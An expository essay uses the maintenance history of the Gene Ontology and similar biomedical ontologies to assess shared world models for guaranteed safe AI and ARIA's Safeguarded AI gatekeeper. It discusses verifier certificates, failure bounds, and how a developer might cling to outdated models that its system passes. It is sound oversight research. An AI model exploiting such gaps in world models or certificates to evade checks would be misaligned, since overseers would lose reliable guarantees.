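# What large scientific ontologies teach about maintaining a shared world model for AI oversight

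## Formal world models for AI oversight and the ontologies they resemble

A formal world model is a machine-readable description of how some part of the world behaves, precise enough for software to work out the consequences of an AI system's actions. Some researchers propose to oversee AI by checking systems against such a model. Many people would have to write it, correct it and keep it consistent for as long as anyone relied on it, and nobody has yet done that at scale. But biologists, clinicians and volunteers have spent decades maintaining something similar, called ontologies, which are machine-readable sets of defined terms for a domain and the logical relations between them. The Gene Ontology, begun in 1998 to describe what genes do, is one of the best documented. Its history, and that of a few others like it, is the closest available evidence on how a shared world model might fare.

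### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the proposal its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they build from three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. The verifier is software that checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

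In one of their examples, an AI agent screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could go into pathogens or toxins and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Without it, a verifier could check only how the agent's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that the agent never approves a sequence on a fixed list. A proof about harm also needs a description of the human body, because the harm occurs there, after the agent approves a sequence.

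Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 of their scale for world models, the developers have no model, and their assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learning system generates causal models, and people test them against models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human domain experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing near the bottom and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9.

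Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for formal proofs. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length, so people need to understand only the checker. They have no comparable way to avoid reading the world model. At level 3, which most resembles what ontology curators do, experts have to go through all of it.

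Every guarantee in the scheme is conditional on the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a system will stay within its specification for *n* steps, but the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the real system will then satisfy the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, a flawless proof covering 100 steps supports a guarantee of about 90 percent, and one covering 1,000 steps supports about 37 percent. For 99 percent over 1,000 steps, the modellers would have to hold ε to about one in a hundred thousand. A better verifier would not improve these figures. The formula also takes ε as given, so somebody has to estimate it by finding out how often the model is wrong.

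Gaps in the world model matter as much as errors. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the model should cover all future effects of the system that bear on the specification, with cautious assumptions where possible. If nobody has entered the fact that a certain protein is toxic, the sequence that encodes it passes the screen, and its certificate is still valid.

The world may be too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can carry its own uncertainty, so an unreliable model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models can exist, and that any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They are right about assumptions, though someone has to keep the explicit ones accurate.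 The argument from capable AI is weaker, because it shows only that some agent could have an accurate model, not that human experts could read and audit one. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where the model has to include human behaviour. To address this, they propose that the model list a range of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check every one. This keeps the model legible, but presumably fewer systems will pass.

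### The Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs a £59 million programme to build these components. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models behind the gatekeeper, because the whole certification depended on them. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would convince scientists worldwide that the approach could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years, and could yield more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. By his game-theoretic analysis, it would then be rational for rival powers to agree to the approach. The programme's tools were eventually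 to support a global assurance mechanism, in which each party could check certificates from the others' AI systems against internationally agreed norms. The shared model would therefore have had to describe the world in a way that rivals all accepted.

ARIA has since given up that plan. It dropped the machine-learning strand first, in November 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still carries the archived call for that strand, which offered £18 million to a single non-profit. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He expected the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce to arrive soon anyway, and had come to think he would probably not select any team.

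Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million has moved to tooling. She also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead work on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page gives a further reason, which is that the planners had thought high-risk, dual-use AI might never become openly available, but it did. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

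The tooling now being funded is largely a system for writing and maintaining formal models. Engineers and scientists already model things in many incompatible ways, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. Ammann wants the system to rest on a shared language in which people can express and combine all of these. ARIA has asked its theory teams for one dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates, including data structures that support version control. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to SQL databases, except that AI agents would be the heaviest users.

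The planned system would add a store on top of the language, where many agents and people could work in parallel, each on a separate copy. It would merge edits by comparing the objects that the text stands for, rather than comparing lines of text as ordinary version control does. When two edits conflict, it would report which constraint they violate. Dead ends would stay in the store as provenance, the record of who or what made a statement, when, and from which source.

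The system could also refuse any edit that arrives without a proof. Ammann writes that every theorem in the store would then be true, provided that the proof checker is correct and the axioms are true. An axiom is a formal statement from which software can reason, such as "every A is a B". If an axiom about the world is false, the store will still accept whatever can be proved from it. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit. For fields such as epidemiology and climate science, where the evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain, she thinks that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness.

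The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann says she is still trying to figure out how to steward the toolkit afterwards as an open-source commons, which she takes to include maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors. Ontology projects have had to answer the same question, some for more than twenty years.

Dalrymple did warn against this comparison in his 2024 thesis. The goal, he wrote, was not to develop an ontology, because no fixed list of the kinds of things in the world could capture its complexity. He wanted the programme to build a "meta-ontology", a framework in which other people can write such lists and models. He gave two examples: ordinary differential equations, and the Semantic Web, a set of standards for machine-readable statements. But *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists OWL,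 a Semantic Web language, among the formats in which the consortium publishes. So the biologists already have a meta-ontology and still have to maintain what they write in it, as users of ARIA's language would. Someone has to write down the causal pathways by which a given AI deployment could do harm, a job Dalrymple gave to AI "copilots" supervised by domain experts.

### One protein in the Gene Ontology

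Cytochrome c is a small protein that helps cells produce energy by carrying electrons. The Gene Ontology project uses the human version as a standard example and describes it in three ways. Its molecular function is *oxidoreductase activity*, which means it takes part in reactions that transfer electrons. Its biological process is *oxidative phosphorylation*, the last stage of energy production. Its cellular component, or location, is the *mitochondrial intermembrane space*, the gap between the mitochondrion's two membranes.

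Each of these three phrases is the name of a term, an entry in the ontology. A term also has a permanent identifier (the one for *mitochondrion* is GO:0005739) and a written definition, for which the Gene Ontology requires a reference. Its relations to other terms are axioms. Because the ontology places the intermembrane space within the mitochondrion, programs called reasoners can derive that cytochrome c is a mitochondrial protein without anyone having recorded it. Reasoners can also report contradictions. A term may have several parents. For example, *hexose biosynthetic process*, the making of six-carbon sugars, comes under both *hexose metabolic process* and *monosaccharide biosynthetic process*.

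The ontology itself defines terms for kinds of function, process and location, but not for particular proteins such as cytochrome c. A separate record, called an annotation, links a protein to a term. Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* lists an annotation's minimum contents as a gene product, a term, a reference (usually a published paper) and an evidence code, which identifies the kind of evidence behind the claim. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups, ranging from experimental evidence to automatic assignment. For example, the code IDA, "inferred from direct assay", applies when a researcher has stained a protein with fluorescent antibodies and seen its location under a microscope.

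Claims about the same gene can differ widely in how well they are supported. Mouse Genome Informatics, the main database of mouse genes, has a record for a gene whose product occupies the same intermembrane space. The claim that the product binds heme, an iron-containing molecule, is based on a direct assay (code IDA). The claim about its location is inferred from an evolutionary ancestor, and the claim that it transfers electrons comes from an electronic annotation. A reader who saw only the three claims could not tell which kind of evidence supported each one.

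The consortium's exchange format requires four provenance fields for each annotation: the reference, the evidence code, the date and the group that assigned it (Gene Ontology, *Gene Product Association Data (GPAD) file description*). Curators, most of them trained biologists, read the papers and write or review terms and annotations.

A list of functions and locations is a static description, whereas a world model has to predict the consequences of an action. The Gene Ontology's Causal Activity Models come closer to doing this. They join separate annotations into pathways and show which activities promote or inhibit others. Aleksander and colleagues count 1,571 of these models as of July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier, and 907 of them are of human pathways. They expect that as the models mature, it will become more feasible to trace how a mutation in one gene affects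 later steps in the pathway.

### The cases

Researchers who ran the genome databases for the fruit fly, the mouse and baker's yeast founded the Gene Ontology in 1998. In July 2025 it had 39,906 terms and 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations drawn from more than 185,000 papers, according to Aleksander and colleagues. These annotations had increased by 14 percent since November 2022 (their paper gives 12 percent). A central team edits the ontology, and curators at the member databases write the annotations. However, only a small minority of annotations have experimental support. According to EMBL-EBI's *Electronic Annotation Methods*, software produces more than 99 percent of the annotations in GOA, the institute's large collection of Gene Ontology annotations.

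UniProt is a protein database and not strictly an ontology, but its curators are among the main users and suppliers of Gene Ontology annotations. Three institutions in Europe and the United States formed it in 2002 around Swiss-Prot, a collection that dates from 1986. Curators have reviewed more than half a million of UniProt's entries, and automatic pipelines fill in the other hundred million or more.

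The OBO Foundry is a federation that now lists well over a hundred ontologies, including the Gene Ontology, covering chemicals, anatomy, cell types, diseases and many other subjects. Its forerunner, a shared collection of open biological ontologies, dates from 2001, and the Foundry published its common principles in 2007. Each ontology has its own editors, and volunteers review new ones against the principles. The ontologies also depend on one another. For example, the fullest edition of the Gene Ontology links to ten others.

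SNOMED CT is the vocabulary that many health systems use in electronic patient records. It came out in 2002 as a merger of an American pathologists' terminology with a British one for clinicians, and it has more than 350,000 concepts. SNOMED International, a non-profit funded by its member countries, edits the core, and national centres add their own extensions.

The Wikimedia movement launched Wikidata in October 2012. It holds structured facts about more than 100 million items, which Wikipedia and anyone else can use. Anyone can edit it, and volunteers' bots make a large share of the edits.

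Cyc is the oldest of the six, and its goal is the closest to a general world model. Douglas Lenat started it in Texas in 1984 to write down common sense in logic so that a machine could reason with it. Its paid staff, based at the company Cycorp since the mid-1990s, have built up tens of millions of assertions, most of which are closed to outsiders.

### Grounds for the comparison

These projects share with the proposed world models the features that make maintenance hard. They have many contributors, who do not all know one another; the 2025 Gene Ontology paper alone has more than a hundred authors. The content is formal, so one wrong axiom can affect distant parts of the model. People review at least part of what goes in. Outsiders then build on the result without rechecking it. For example, biologists use the Gene Ontology to interpret experiments, and clinical researchers use it to rank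 candidate disease genes. However, ontologies mostly classify, while a world model must predict, and few people have had a motive to deceive gene curators. These differences limit the comparison and need a separate test.

Formal world models for AI oversight and scientific ontologies already overlap in one task, screening DNA orders for sequences that make a microbe dangerous to people. Dalrymple and colleagues chose this task as an example for guaranteed safe AI, and gene curators already have part of the knowledge it requires. The Gene Ontology Consortium recently reworked its terms for the ways microbes subvert their hosts, and Aleksander and colleagues write that one use of the new terms is to help meet US government requirements for this screening.

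## How a change is proposed, reviewed and released

Many ontologies, including the Gene Ontology, keep their source files on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared code. Ontology editors have largely adopted the programmers' routine. *A change language for ontologies and knowledge graphs* (Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how that routine usually works in biology.

A change starts with an issue, a public post requesting it. Any user can open one, usually in ordinary English. An ontology editor reads the request, works out what it means for the terms and axioms, and makes the edit in a specialised program such as Protégé. The editor then submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits kept separate from the main version until someone approves it. A few users have the technical skill to write the pull request themselves.

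Software then tests the pull request. *The Ontology of Biological Attributes (OBA)* describes tests that check that each new term is unique and logically consistent with the rest. A curator reviews the edit, and a maintainer merges it into the main version. Most users see the change only in the next release, which is a dated copy of the whole ontology. Almost anyone may propose a change, but only a small group may accept one, and they are often slow. In a survey by Hegde and colleagues, only 17 percent of ontology users were very or extremely satisfied with the wait.

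The issue records the request and any argument about it, and the pull request records the edit and the approval. Some projects also record this history in the term itself. Editors of Mondo, a disease ontology, must give each retired term a link to the GitHub issue and a reason from a fixed list, such as "out of scope" or "term split" (Mondo's *merging and obsoleting*). Someone who finds the term later can then read the discussion that led to its retirement.

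The OBO Foundry's *Principle: Notification of Changes* recommends that editors announce planned retirements and major rearrangements at least seven days before a release, so that users can object or update their own data. A release note published with the release does not count as advance notice. New terms need no announcement.

### Retiring a term

Papers and databases cite ontology terms by identifier, so editors make an unwanted term obsolete instead of deleting it. They keep the identifier and mark the term as unfit for further use. The OBO Foundry's *Principle: Stability of Term Meaning* requires them to remove all of the term's logical axioms and to remove or replace every use of it elsewhere in the ontology. If A is part of B and B is part of C, an editor who makes B obsolete has to state that A is part of C, or the ontology loses that connection. Editors keep the written definition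 so that people can still find out what the term meant.

A retired term can link to other terms in either of two ways. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term* tells editors to use "replaced by" when another term takes its place, and "consider" when there is no replacement but some existing terms might suit. Software can follow a "replaced by" link automatically, but a "consider" link requires a person to choose.

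Editors can also restore an obsolete term. They remove the obsolete label and the links, announce the restoration publicly and add a comment that the term was reinstated (Gene Ontology Consortium's *Restoring an Obsolete Ontology Term*). This works only because nobody has reused the term's identifier.

### The case of methylated histone binding

DNA winds around proteins called histones. Enzymes called writers attach chemical tags, such as methyl groups, to the histones, and enzymes called erasers remove them. Proteins called readers recognise the tags and bring other molecules to them.

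The Gene Ontology used to have a term, *methylated histone binding* (GO:0035064), for any protein that binds a histone with a methyl group on it. The term fit readers, which recognise the group, but also erasers, which have to bind the histone to remove the group, so the same annotation was true of proteins that do quite different things. Aleksander and colleagues wrote that such terms did not sufficiently capture the biological relevance of the binding. The consortium retired it together with *acetylated histone binding* and related terms, and created new ones that specify the histone's role. For erasers and for writers, which add groups, the histone is the substrate, which the enzyme acts on. A reader is an adaptor that brings together a protein and a specific form of histone, according to the definition in FlyBase's *CV Term Report* (2026). The ontology now has more than 200 terms for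 histone modification and reading. One position on one histone, H3K36, has separate terms for adding methyl groups, recognising them and removing them.

The retired entry is still public, for example as *Category:GO:0035064 ! obsolete methylated histone binding* on GONUTS, a wiki about Gene Ontology terms. The page includes the identifier, the definition and a comment that curators should use *histone reader activity* "or a child" of it. The link to that term is labeled "consider". If the editors had used "replaced by", software could have moved every annotation to *histone reader activity*, including those of any erasers. Even the true readers would have been placed under the most general reader term. Instead, curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand for this group of terms.

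The term *methylated histone binding* was not false, but it was too vague, especially for the consortium's causal models, where it matters whether a protein changes a histone or only recognises it. Reader proteins do bind methylated histones, and there was no contradiction for a reasoner to find. People who maintain a world model should expect many revisions of this kind, because its first authors will not know which distinctions later users will need.

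### Why the Gene Ontology stopped merging terms

Until 2022, editors who found two terms for the same thing could merge them by keeping one and listing the other's identifier as its "alternative ID". The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Merging Ontology Terms* (last reviewed in January 2022) describes a laborious process that lost information. The editor deleted the removed term's logical definition, turned its name into a synonym of the kept term, and could keep only one of the two creation dates. The removed term no longer had its own entry where someone could look up what had happened to it.

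Merging terms also led to further merges. If an editor merged X into Y, *regulation of X* and *regulation of Y* became equivalent, and the editor had to merge those too. A merge could also break older links. The consortium's instructions describe a case where an editor had retired GO:0048126 and marked it as replaced by GO:0030722. When an editor later tried to merge GO:0030722 into GO:0007312, an automated check failed because the "replaced by" link now pointed to an identifier that was no longer a term's main one. Someone had to redirect the link by hand.

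Aleksander and colleagues report that editors now retire the unwanted term and give it a "replaced by" link. This adds little more than an extra entry to the file, and the old term keeps its own definition and a place to record why it was retired.

### From growth to pruning

The Gene Ontology grew from 16,139 terms in February 2004 to 40,810 in January 2015, according to *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018). It grew as curators requested terms that they needed to record findings but that the ontology lacked. Aleksander and colleagues write that such requests still come in, but less often, because the ontology's coverage of most areas of biology is now reasonably complete.

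For the past five years the consortium has focused more on reviewing whole branches from the top down. Between November 2022 and July 2025 it added 768 terms and retired 4,173, which shrank the ontology by about 8 percent. Of the retired terms, 2,600 described processes, 1,483 described functions and 90 described locations in the cell.

Many of the retired terms were too elaborate. *Histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus*, for example, combines a reaction and its circumstances in one term, and curators can now express this by linking simpler terms in a causal model. Others were duplicates. *DNA methylation on cytosine* was listed as a process, although there was already a term for the function of the enzyme that carries it out. The consortium retired more than 1,000 terms in the enzyme branch alone, some of them for reactions with chemicals that play no part in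 normal physiology. Users had also complained that their analyses returned long lists of nearly identical terms.

*Measuring the Evolution of Ontology Complexity* cites a study by Leonelli and colleagues, who identified five circumstances in which curators change the Gene Ontology. These are new discoveries, anomalies within the ontology, a wider scope, differences in how research communities use words, and new types of relation between terms. A world model would presumably need maintenance for the last four reasons even if nothing new were learned about the world.

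### Edits as commands

GitHub displays an edit as lines of text removed and added, which is of little use to a biologist. Specialised tools compare axioms, but when an editor moves a term from one parent to another, they report the move as a deletion and an insertion. In the survey by Hegde and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said it was very important to understand changes in the ontologies they used, but only 8 percent were satisfied with the ways they could view those changes.

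Hegde and colleagues built the Knowledge Graph Change Language, or KGCL. It classifies the common kinds of edit and gives each a command in restricted English that software can parse without ambiguity, such as "move 'Parkinson disease' under 'neurodegenerative disease'". The same command can request a change or describe one already made.

To run the commands, a user opens an issue containing "Hey ontobot! apply:" and a list of them. A program called Ontobot then edits the ontology file and opens a pull request. In the paper's example, a user asks for a new synonym for a disease in Mondo, and at least one curator has to approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. BioPortal, a website for browsing ontologies, has forms that generate the commands for the user. At the time of the paper, the forms covered adding and removing synonyms and renaming and retiring terms in four ontologies,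 including the Gene Ontology.

Ontobot reduces the editor's typing, but the curator still has to make the same judgements. Retiring *methylated histone binding* takes one line of KGCL, but that line does nothing about the 2,000 annotations. KGCL also lacked full support for the logical definitions that many OBO ontologies use, and had no commands yet for merging or splitting concepts, although edits of these kinds are the most likely to have distant effects.

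ARIA's plan, as Ammann sets it out, goes much further. KGCL describes an edit by its meaning, but the ontology is still a text file, and GitHub merges it line by line. Two curators who change neighbouring lines can get a conflict even if their edits are unrelated. If they change distant lines, GitHub will merge the edits even when together they produce a contradiction, which only a later test can catch. ARIA's store would merge objects instead of lines, and is meant to report such a contradiction during the merge. That would be an improvement on what ontology editors have now, but it would not have helped with the histone terms, because they violated no constraint.

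### Imports and old versions

Ontologies also depend on one another. *The Xenopus phenotype ontology*, which describes abnormalities in a laboratory frog, draws on a separate ontology of the frog's anatomy. Each build downloads the current anatomy release and generates phenotype terms for most of the body parts in it, so released changes to the anatomy ontology reach the phenotype ontology at its next build.

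The Gene Ontology has the same problem because it links its enzyme terms to outside catalogues of chemical reactions, chiefly Rhea and the Enzyme Commission's list, and those catalogues also retire entries. Aleksander and colleagues report that the consortium had to update over 2,000 of these links. It has since added an automatic check that every link leads to a valid identifier.

Other websites hold copies of the ontology, and these can go out of date unnoticed. An undated page on a plant-biology portal, Planteome's *Term Information*, lists *methylated histone binding* as a current term, with an empty comment field. The page may predate the term's retirement, but a visitor can't tell. The Gene Ontology Consortium warns against relying on third-party copies for this reason in its *Best Practices* for outside resources.

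The consortium archives its releases on its website and on Zenodo, a public research repository, and asks authors to cite the release they used. It is easy to cite the wrong date. Aleksander and colleagues' paper gives the date of its baseline release as 3 November 2025, but the link beside it leads to the release of 3 November 2022. Most authors do not report a version at all. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) examined 186 articles, nearly all of which used the Gene Ontology or a similar collection of gene sets. Authors reported the version they had used for 18 of the 235 analyses in these articles.

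The version used can change the result of an enrichment analysis, in which a researcher takes a list of genes that stood out in an experiment and looks for terms that appear in their annotations more often than chance would explain. Many researchers do this with online tools whose owners have stopped updating the data. In 2016, Wadi and colleagues found that outdated tools recovered only 26 percent of the processes and pathways that current data would have shown, according to *FunSet*, a paper on a newer tool. *GOATOOLS*, another such paper, reports their conclusion that old data had affected thousands of recent studies, mainly by making gene lists look less significant than they were.

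*FunSet* reports a small test that points the same way. The test analysed one list of suspected cancer genes with data from 2013 and again with data from 2018. The later run found 630 terms, 364 of them new, and dropped 64 of the earlier ones. About four fifths of the earlier terms reappeared, but they made up less than half of the later results.

*Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology* (Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis, 2018) reports the largest measurement. They analysed 2,573 published gene lists, most of them more than nine years old, using both the version current at each list's publication and the January 2018 version. The average number of significant terms rose from 21 to 110. They counted a list as stable if its two results were more alike than those of 95 percent of pairs of unrelated lists. By this standard, 53 percent of all lists were stable, with 71 percent stable among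 lists up to ten years old and 38 percent among the oldest. They acknowledge that the standard is low, since results that overlapped by only about 1 percent could pass.

Tomczak and colleagues found even less agreement when they analysed gene signatures from 104 disease studies with successive versions of the Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. Researchers have known since 1981 that the body produces a protein called interferon-gamma in response to influenza. But the response to interferon-gamma showed up in the influenza data only with versions from 2012 onwards, because the Gene Ontology had no term for it until March 2008, and up to 2011 only 15 human genes had an annotation to that term. A researcher who ran the analysis in 2010 would have missed the response and seen no error message.

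Groß and colleagues, however, found results surprisingly stable once they counted closely related terms as matches (cited in Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025, *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*). That seems a fair way to count, but Jacobson and colleagues note that the conclusion is based on two gene lists. None of these comparisons goes beyond 2018, so they measure the effects of growth and not of the recent pruning.

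### What a stored guarantee would have to record

In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier's certificate is the counterpart of a published gene analysis. It would have to name the version of the world model and list the axioms that the proof uses. Only 18 of 235 gene analyses reported comparable details, so voluntary reporting probably won't be enough. The verifier should refuse to issue a certificate that omits the version or the axioms.

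When an editor changes or retires an axiom, software could then find every certificate that depends on it and rerun the proofs. Logging changes in a language like KGCL would make the search easy. If the old term has a "replaced by" link, the software could substitute the new term and retry the proof. If it has only a "consider" link, someone has to decide what the guarantee now means, as the curators did for each of the histone annotations.

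Ammann wants ARIA's store to check new facts incrementally, without rechecking the whole database. This works for the proofs themselves, because a proof from given axioms stays valid when more are added. But a certificate also depends on the model having no relevant gaps, so it may need rechecking when a curator fills one, such as the missing toxic protein in the DNA-screening example, even though none of the axioms in its proof has changed.

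Someone also has to decide what happens to an AI system between the change and the new proof. The Gene Ontology lets users stay on an old release for as long as they like, and its archive makes this easy. Biologists have little reason to prefer outdated data, but a company would have a strong reason if its system passed under last year's world model and failed under this year's. The oversight scheme would therefore need rules for when an old certificate expires.

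## What automated logic checks catch and what they miss

Changing one axiom in a large ontology can alter the classification of many other terms, often more than a reviewer could trace by hand. Reasoners trace these effects by deriving what the axioms imply, and they report any term that the axioms make impossible. They missed the retired term *methylated histone binding* because it contradicted nothing, and they also miss many worse errors.

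### How a reasoner classifies an ontology

Automated logic checks rely mostly on four kinds of axiom. A subclass axiom states that every A is a B, for example that every neuron is a cell. A part-of axiom states that every A is part of some B. A disjointness axiom states that nothing is both an A and a B. A logical definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions for being an A, so anything that meets them counts as an A.

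The reasoner can use definitions to classify terms automatically. The Cell Ontology, which has 3,228 terms for types of cell, defines *tuft cell of thymus*, in simplified form, as "a tuft cell that is part of the thymus". Suppose an editor adds a new kind of tuft cell and records only that it is part of the thymic medulla. If the ontology already states that the medulla is part of the thymus, the reasoner will classify the new cell as a kind of *tuft cell of thymus*, although nobody wrote that link.

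SNOMED CT works the same way. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) distinguishes SNOMED CT's stated relationships, which an author writes, from its inferred relationships, which software derives. Users mostly see the inferred version.

The Cell Ontology's editors used to sort many epithelial cells by hand, using a mixture of origin, shape and location. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editors now record each cell's properties and let a reasoner do the sorting.

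A term is unsatisfiable if the axioms imply that it can't have any members. This happens when an editor places the term under two disjoint classes, or when a longer chain of axioms has the same effect. The reasoner can identify which axioms conflict, but an editor has to work out which of them is wrong.

### The EL family of logics

Ontologies mostly use description logics, a family of formal languages that differ in what an author can state. The more an author can state in a language, the longer a reasoner may take. EL and its extensions, which SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology use for classification, are fairly restrictive. An author can join conditions with "and", and can state that every A has a relation to some B. The extensions add ways to state that two classes share no members and rules for combining relations, such as that a part of a part is a part. EL has no "or", no general "not"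 and no "only". It also can't express counts, so an author can't state that a hand has five fingers.

In exchange, reasoning is fast. An EL reasoner applies a few rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. If every A is a B and every B is a C, it adds that every A is a C. If every A is part of some B and every B is a C, it adds that every A is part of some C. It never has to test alternatives or retract a conclusion. With *n* named terms, there are at most *n*² subclass facts to find, plus at most *n*² for each relation, so the work grows as a fixed power of *n*. SNOMED CT's 378,000 concepts allow at most about 143 billion subclass facts, and the actual number is a tiny fraction of that because most pairs of concepts are unrelated.

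Allowing "or" in the ontology language can make these checks much slower. If a cell is in the gut or the lung, the reasoner has to consider both cases, and each further "or" can double the number of combinations. Thirty independent choices give more than a billion combinations. Reasoners for richer languages can avoid most of these cases, but their methods don't always work. Editors of very large ontologies therefore accept a weaker language so that they can reclassify the whole ontology after an edit.

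### Taxon constraints and the taste receptor cell

Earlier versions of the Cell Ontology stated that taste receptor cells are part of the tongue. That is true of people, but the ontology covers many species, including insects and other arthropods, which have taste receptor cells and no tongue.

Tan and colleagues use this case to explain taxon constraints, which record the groups of organisms in which a cell type or body part occurs. A constraint can state that a cell type occurs only in a certain group, never in it, or at least sometimes in it. Written out as axioms, the clash over the tongue needs five statements:

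- Every taste receptor cell is part of some tongue.
- Every tongue belongs to a chordate, the group that includes the vertebrates.
- Any part of something that belongs to a chordate also belongs to a chordate.
- Some taste receptor cells belong to arthropods.
- Nothing belongs to both a chordate and an arthropod.

Subclass axioms describe every member of a class, so they cannot express that *some* taste receptor cells belong to arthropods. The editors work around this with a "witness class", a dummy term added only to expose contradictions. Its axioms make it a kind of taste receptor cell that belongs to an arthropod. The reasoner then derives from the claim about the tongue that the dummy also belongs to a chordate, and reports the dummy as unsatisfiable. An editor can correct the claim before it enters the ontology.

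The check works only if someone has recorded that arthropods have these cells. Without that statement, the other four are consistent. The reasoner would infer that all taste receptor cells belong to chordates and report no problem.

The same method catches mistakes that arise when people combine ontologies. Entomologists call one segment of an insect's leg the tibia, after the vertebrate bone. *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* considers what would happen if someone classified the fruit fly's tibia as a kind of vertebrate tibia because the names match. The vertebrate tibia is a bone, only vertebrates have bones, and the fly's tibia occurs in flies, so the fly's term would become unsatisfiable.

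The Gene Ontology had introduced such constraints earlier, mainly to check annotations. *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development* (Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall, 2010) describes 443 constraints of the form "only in this group" and two of the form "never in this group". One restricted lactation to mammals. Each week a script looked for annotations that broke a constraint. It found two annotations that gave fruit-fly proteins a role in the light reaction of photosynthesis and eight that placed fruit-fly proteins in a bacterial flagellum. Software had made these annotations based on weak matches between short stretches of protein.

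The script flagged 5,874 of about 1.7 million annotations. About 5,000 of them carried one of two evidence codes, and their typical mistake was to place a viral protein in "endosome lumen" instead of using the ontology's separate term for the host cell's compartment. Of the remaining flagged annotations, 77 percent came from unvetted automatic pipelines.

Sometimes the error was in the ontology. Curators had annotated bacterial proteins to *sensory perception*, whose definition described an organism receiving a stimulus and recognising it. Bacteria do that, but the term was classified under *cognition*, so its editors had meant a process in a nervous system. The editors removed the bacterial annotations and added a sentence to the definition.

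A constraint can also be wrong, either so tight that it flags correct annotations or so loose that it misses errors. Deegan and colleagues deliberately began with constraints that were too tight and relaxed them when valid annotations violated them. This seems sensible, because people notice false alarms more readily than missed errors. The approach only works where there is plenty of good data to trigger the false alarms.

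Writing constraints also takes a lot of work. *Eliciting the Functional Taxonomy from protein annotations and taxa* describes writing them by hand for almost 40,000 Gene Ontology terms as impractical, and presents software that generates them from how often annotations pair each term with each group of organisms. This saves labour but makes the check less independent of the annotations. If an automatic pipeline has spread the same mistake widely enough, the software may learn it as a rule.

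### Term Matrix: rules that allow exceptions

A subclass axiom allows no exceptions, but generalizations in biology often have them. In an example from Tan and colleagues, an editor defines a Lamp5 neuron as any cortical interneuron of a certain origin that expresses the gene *LAMP5*. The reasoner will then include Lamp5 Lhx6 neurons, which also express the gene but form a distinct group when researchers compare the activity of many genes. This conclusion follows logically from the definition but is biologically wrong. One remedy they suggest is to move claims that hold only for most members into notes that the reasoner ignores. The ontology then no longer implies anything false about the exceptions, but the reasoner can't check the notes.

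Gene Ontology curators have found a way to state what is usually true without putting it in the ontology's logic. Some processes have so little to do with each other that one gene rarely takes part in both. Disjointness can't express this, because declaring protein folding and transfer RNA processing disjoint means only that no process is both. A gene could still take part in both processes.

*Term Matrix* (Wood, Carbon and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that takes a list of terms and shows, in a grid, how many genes are annotated to both terms in each pair. Curators look for pairs that share only a few genes and read the evidence behind each one. They had been making such comparisons for fission yeast about twice a year since before the tool existed. Wood and colleagues then compared five basic processes, such as DNA replication, with 40 others in six species from yeast to humans.

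Many of the odd pairs came from misread experiments. Cells with too little of the protein SLBP grow slowly and accumulate at the stage where they copy their DNA, so curators had annotated SLBP to *DNA replication*, in which it plays no part. Other pairs came from errors in the ontology. It had listed *protein citrullination*, which alters an amino acid inside a protein, as a way of making free citrulline, so every protein involved in citrullination also appeared to make free citrulline.

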